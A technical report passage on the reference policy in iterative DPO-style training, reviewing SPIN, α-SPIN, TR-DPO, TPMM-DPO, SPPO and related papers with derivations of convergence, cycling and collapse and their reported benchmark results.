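In SPIN, the reward is the log-ratio of the dataset's distribution to the current policy, so it shrinks as the policy improves. Assuming exact training and unlimited data, resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round leads the policy to the dataset's distribution, provided beta is above 0.5. Under the same assumptions, keeping the first model as the reference leads to a different distribution.

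The labels depend only on where the responses came from, so changing the reference doesn't change the reward that explains them. The implicit reward, however, is now relative to $\pi_0$:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Self-play stops when a round returns the policy it started with. Setting $\pi_{t+1}$ and $\pi_t$ to the same policy, $\pi_\infty$, and solving gives

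$$\pi_\infty(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

This is a geometric mixture of the first model and the target. In log-probability, it is halfway between them when beta is 1, but only a sixth of the way from the first model to the target when beta is 5.

The policy stops short because the loss works against improvements the policy has already made. When responses are sampled from an improved policy, their average log-ratio against the first model equals the KL divergence between the two, which is positive. SPIN labels these responses as rejected, so the loss pushes their log-ratio down. At the stopping point, this exactly balances the loss's upward push on the dataset responses.

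The policy may never reach that point. If $e_t$ is its distance from the stopping point in log-odds, subtracting the two equations gives

$$e_{t+1} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,e_t$$

The distance shrinks only if beta is above 1, and the policy crosses from one side to the other in every round. In the earlier SPIN example, the first model gives response A a probability of 50% and the dataset gives it 60%. A fixed reference would produce these probabilities:

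| Beta | Stopping point | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 53% | 55% | 53% | 54% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 69% | 31% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 98% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

A beta high enough for stability therefore keeps the policy less than halfway to the target. For exact SPIN training, resetting the reference is better because it has the right stopping point and is stable over a wider range of betas.

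With a mixture, the same algebra gives the target a weight of $1/\big(1+\beta(1-\alpha)\big)$, and beta must be above $1/(1+\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.95, the weight on the target is 95% at a beta of 1 and 80% at a beta of 5. Some pull towards the first model therefore lowers the target's weight only slightly at a moderate beta, but more at a high one.

### Mixing the first model into SPIN

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, tested this mixture under the name α-SPIN. They wanted to make SPIN more stable by adding a penalty for moving away from the first model, and they show that the penalty only changes the reference policy:

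$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + c(x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the geometric mixture defined above. If there are only two possible responses, and the previous policy gives one of them a probability of 90% while the first model gives it 50%, an equally weighted mixture gives it 75%.

The mixture is easy to use in the loss. Its log-probability is the weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels between the chosen and rejected responses. Generating text from it is much harder, because the constant for the whole response doesn't split into constants for each token. Alami and colleagues trained a separate sampler and concluded that it needed more work. In their main experiments, they took the rejected responses from earlier policies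 instead.

The α-SPIN experiments used three rounds of training on Google's small Gemma 2B model with the UltraChat dataset. When $\alpha$ was below 0.8, the model stayed too close to its starting point and its scores barely improved, so the paper reports only results for 0.95. On MT-Bench, α-SPIN seemed to beat ordinary SPIN mainly on humanities and science questions. The paper shows these scores only in a chart by category, which is weak evidence that the extra penalty helps.

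They give more detail on a second change, which draws the rejected responses from the last two policies instead of only the latest. With $\alpha$ at 0.95 in both cases, the results were:

| Round | Six-test average, latest policy | Six-test average, last two | GSM8K, latest policy | GSM8K, last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.63 | 46.65 | 18.20 | 19.33 |
| 2 | 46.57 | 47.19 | 17.66 | 20.39 |
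| 3 | 46.69 | 47.60 | 18.12 | 21.23 |

The two set-ups are the same in the first round, when only the first model exists, so the 1.1-point gap on GSM8K in that round is noise. The 3.1-point gap in the third round is probably real. Sampling from all earlier policies, which game theorists call fictitious play, gave slightly higher scores in writing, humanities and science, and slightly lower scores in reasoning.

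The exact theory predicts the opposite, because rejected responses from an older policy move the solution away from the target. One possible explanation is that training never gets near that solution. Older responses differ more from the dataset, so they may provide a clearer signal over the short distance that training covers.

### Resetting the reference within a run

The reference can also be reset without generating new responses. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) move the reference during a single run on a fixed set of preference pairs. Their method, TR-DPO, is named after trust-region optimisation, which limits each step to a region around the current point. Because the pairs never change, the experiments isolate the effect of the reference better than self-play does.

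TR-DPO has two versions. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's after every step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

Gorbatovski and colleagues address the problem that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen responses. As the margins grow, the loss flattens, which may make this decline hard to reverse. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the margins to zero and restores the loss's curvature. In a small artificial task, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences absent from the data, while TR-DPO, which resets the reference during training, moved it away from them.

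They also trained Llama 3 8B, starting from both an SFT model and the instruction-following version. AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length:

| Method | SFT model, AlpacaEval 2 | SFT model, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| Soft update, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| Hard update, $\tau = 32$ | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

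The DPO scores come from the SimPO paper. Yuan and colleagues, who developed HyPO, measured a score of 24.3 on AlpacaEval 2 for DPO starting from the same kind of SFT model. Compared with that score, TR-DPO's lead shrinks from about 9 points to about 3.

Results with the older Pythia models were mixed. GPT-4 compared 500 responses per setting. At 6.9 billion parameters, the soft version lost to DPO on both dialogue and summarisation, while the hard version won on both. At 12 billion parameters, both versions beat DPO on dialogue but lost narrowly on summarisation.

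The soft updates keep the reference very close to the policy. If the parameters move steadily, a reference with $\alpha$ at 0.8 trails the policy by only a quarter of a step. Beta then does little more than scale the gradient, as in online DPO with a moving reference, and only the learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the policy moves from the first model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that moving the reference policy forward can work better than lowering beta, although the idealised formula implies that the two have the same effect. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and TR-DPO at several betas and had GPT-4 grade its answers to 150 provocative prompts. The two methods did about equally well when the policy stayed close to the first model. As the KL divergence grew, DPO's quality fell earlier, and TR-DPO reached a higher peak. So two policies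 equally far from the first model can differ in quality depending on the path that training took, which the formula leaves out because it describes only the end point.

### When noisy labels carry over

In self-play, resetting the reference also carries the mistakes of one round into the next. As a remedy, Fu and Xue (2026) tested a merged reference in *TPMM-DPO*, averaging the parameters of all the policies so far after each round and using the result as the next reference. They learn the weights in the average by minimising a preference loss on the merged model, with an added term that discourages putting all the weight on one policy.

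They ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B with beta at 0.1. A reward model ranked the policy's responses, and Fu and Xue then deliberately reversed some of the labels. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to those of the SFT model:

| Labels reversed | Round 1, both methods | Round 2, previous policy | Round 3, previous policy | Round 2, merged | Round 3, merged |
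|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

The third round was worse than the second with ordinary resets when 10% or 30% of the labels were reversed. With 10% reversed, the decline was larger on prompts from another dataset, from 57.4 to 51.1. Using the merged reference prevented the decline.

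The fall probably comes from the policy fitting individual wrong labels in a training set of 12,000 examples, with later rounds then building on those errors. Random label reversals alone shouldn't cause it. If 10% of labels are wrong, the correct response still wins 90% of comparisons, so with unlimited data the noise would shrink the ideal gap without changing its direction.

Label noise can't fully explain the merged reference's success, because the merged reference led by 6.9 points even with no reversed labels. It may be a better model, since its parameters come partly from fitting the preferences. With 10% of the labels reversed, a plain average of the earlier policies scored 63.7 in the third round, compared with 68.4 for a merge with learned weights. A version of DPO that corrects the loss for reversed labels scored 65.9, which suggests that much of the gain is available without merging.

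Fu and Xue did not test keeping the first model as the reference for all three rounds. Their results therefore show that the latest policy can be a poor reference when labels are noisy, but not that moving the reference is worse than keeping it fixed.

### Do traits grow from round to round?

A consistent preference for a trait should be more dangerous than noise. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by giving models a trait and training them repeatedly on their own output. The traits included superstitious optimism, a mystical tone they call "bliss", contempt for humanity, and a tendency to give harmful advice.

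In the DPO experiments, a first round on 100 pairs introduced the trait into Qwen3-4B. In each later round, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This imitates users who always prefer the newer version. Training either continued from the latest model, which also became the reference, or started again from the original model, with the original as the reference.

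When training continued from the latest model, superstition and bliss grew strongly over the rounds and sometimes became extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice barely increased. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level. The one exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where the increase stopped after the second round.

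Beta ranged from 0.025 to 0.4 across the runs. Superstition grew at most of these values, so no beta in this range reliably prevented it. The lowest betas mainly made the text worse. Coherence dropped sharply in three superstition runs, all with a beta of 0.025 or 0.05 and at least 120 pairs per round. In other runs the text still read well, though the sentences often became very short.

It is tempting to credit the fixed reference for the difference, but the starting weights changed along with it. The provenance formula helps to separate the two. The chosen responses come from $\pi_t$ and the rejected ones from $\pi_0$, so the reward is $\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$. Let $d_t$ be the difference in log-odds between the current policy and the original. Exact training would give

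$$d_{t+1} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)d_t \;\text{ with resets}, \qquad d_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,d_t \;\text{ with a fixed reference}$$

At a beta of 0.1, a trait would grow 11-fold in each round with resets and 10-fold with a fixed reference. If exact solutions predicted the results well, both set-ups should have amplified the traits.

They differed because each round was short, with 20 to 80 updates, and could move the model only so far from its starting weights. These distances can add up across rounds only if each run continues from the last instead of restarting from the original model. The starting weights therefore probably mattered more than the reference. A run that continued from the latest weights but used the original model as the reference would settle the question, but Roe and colleagues didn't include one.

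SPIN instead labels the model's own responses as rejected, so it lowers a trait that is more common in the policy than in the dataset. Amplification is a danger mainly when a judge or users choose between the model's responses and consistently prefer the trait. The tests also used only 12 evaluation questions per trait, with a language model as the grader. Repeated SFT on the model's own output rarely strengthened a trait.

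### Cycles and collapse

Resets can cause trouble even when every label is an honest preference and training is exact. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies a model with two settings. The weight $\alpha$ determines how closely the reference follows the policy, as in the geometric mixture above. The weight $\lambda$ is the share of responses that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The main analysis uses IPO, because its solution has an explicit formula. The paper writes an inverse beta, and with the report's beta the update is

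$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(W_t(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $W_t(y)$ is the response's win rate against the sampled mix. With $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, this is the SPPO update.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2} + a$. The number $a$ is the cycle margin. The balanced policy gives each response a third, and exact training leaves it unchanged. But if A becomes slightly more common, C gains because it beats A, then B gains because it beats C, and so on. The policy circles the balance point, spiralling outwards if

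$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With a cycle margin of 0.2, each response wins 70% of its comparisons with the next one. If all responses are sampled from the current policy and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the left side is 2.14 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.86 at a beta of 0.5. A small imbalance grows by about 46% per round at the lower beta and shrinks by about 7% per round at the higher one. A full circle at a beta of 0.1 takes about seven rounds, so a typical experiment of three or four rounds would show only part of one, which researchers could mistake for steady improvement.

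With full resets, $\alpha$ is 1 and the condition holds at every beta. This doesn't contradict SPPO's convergence theorem, which covers only the average policy over all rounds.

The appendix extends the analysis to the DPO loss. The second term becomes 16 times as large, because near an even split the log-odds change four times as fast as the probability. The same example gives:

| Beta | IPO | DPO |
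|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.14 | 22.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

DPO therefore needs a beta about four times as high as IPO does for the same stability. At a beta of 0.1, even a fixed reference policy wouldn't be enough, because the second term alone is 21.3.

There is also a guarantee that holds for any preferences and any starting policy. For IPO, the policy converges to a single point if

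$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert P - \tfrac{1}{2} \rVert < 1$$

where the last factor measures how far the table of win probabilities, $P$, is from all even splits. In the three-response cycle it is 0.35. With full on-policy sampling, the guarantee needs a beta above 0.17 if the reference is fixed and above 1.7 if $\alpha$ is 0.9. It is cautious, since the example is locally stable at 0.5.

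The corresponding guarantee for DPO proves that safe settings exist, but it is too weak to help a developer choose them. It requires some responses from the fixed source, and it depends on the square of the sampling probability of the least likely response. With three equally likely starting responses, half of the sampling on-policy and a fixed reference, beta would have to be above 72. For a real language model, the smallest probability is close to zero, so the required beta is extremely large.

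If preferences are consistent, the problem is collapse instead of cycling. Suppose the responses can be ranked so that each one does at least as well as the one below it against every opponent. With full resets, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the top response's probability goes to 100% under both IPO and DPO. With a mixture, the policy keeps some variety, but it can still come close to a single answer if the effective beta from the start of the section, $\beta(1-\alpha)$, is small. Starting from a more varied model doesn't prevent collapse under full resets, because the updates eventually outweigh its influence.

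To test these predictions, the researchers built 7,497 sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They simulated IPO for 3,000 rounds without training a language model. Following the policy more closely or lowering beta made the cycles larger and the collapse more severe, as predicted.

Only 118 of the sets contained cycles, while 4,924 were strongly consistent. The cycles may be partly due to the method, which picked a quality at random for each pair, so one pair might be ranked by helpfulness and the next by verbosity. On this evidence, collapse is a more common concern than cycling.

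### The case for resets

However, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in reinforcement learning, training against a fixed reference can make the best responses much rarer even while the average reward rises. The paper measures coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best response. In its example, the first model needs at most six.

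The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, raises a response's score in proportion to how far its reward is above average, multiplied by how often the policy produces it. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, a good one has 0.9 and 70%, and a bad one has 0 and 13%. The average reward is 0.80. A small step raises the good response's score about twice as much as the best one's, because its reward is half as far above average but the policy produces it about four times as often. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the best response is slightly less likely than before.

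In the example Huang and colleagues construct, this continues until the best response is exponentially rare. Its gradient then almost vanishes, and training needs an exponential number of steps to recover. They call this coverage collapse and prove it can happen with exact gradients and separate parameters for every response.

A KL penalty towards the first model doesn't prevent it. The policy can get close to the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty does little until the best response has already become rare. A strong penalty protects the best response but keeps the policy far from the optimum.

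Resets avoid this dilemma. Each round can use a high beta, which keeps the policy close to its reference and makes the round's problem easy to solve. The exact solution multiplies every probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the best response never becomes less likely relative to any other. The exponents add across rounds, so 100 such rounds at a beta of 10 reach the same policy as one exact round at 0.1, without the dangerous optimisation path that the single round would take. Huang and colleagues prove that this works for several algorithms, including variants of PPO and GRPO, when only the last layer of the model is trained.

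None of these proofs covers the DPO loss. The closest method in the paper uses a squared error to fit the difference between two log-ratios to a known difference in reward. Coverage collapse comes from the shape of the expected-reward objective. The DPO loss has a different shape, since it is convex in the log-ratios on a fixed set of pairs. A network's shared parameters can still lower the chosen response's probability under DPO, but through a different mechanism.

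*One-Way Policy Optimization for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument for resets in training with an answer checker. Once the policy is far enough ahead of a fixed reference, the KL penalty can outweigh the reward and reverse an update that would have improved the model. In DPO, the reference can weaken the update from a preference pair but never reverse it, so this reason for resets also applies less directly.

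When one answer is best and the reward is known, both theories predict that repeated resets concentrate the policy on that answer. Huang and colleagues count this as success because they want the highest reward, while *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* counts it as collapse because it aims to preserve a range of answers when people's preferences differ. The cycling result has no counterpart in Huang and colleagues' setting, since a fixed reward can't rank three responses in a circle.

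They also favour similar betas. In both analyses, a higher beta makes each reset safer but requires more rounds. They differ on whether the accumulated movement should have a limit. Resets suit mathematics problems with a reliable checker, because there is little reason to keep probability on wrong answers. But if 55% of people prefer one style of condolence letter to another, a model that always writes the first style exaggerates their preference. Chat models train on both kinds of prompt, often in the same run, and all of these methods apply the same reference rule to every prompt.
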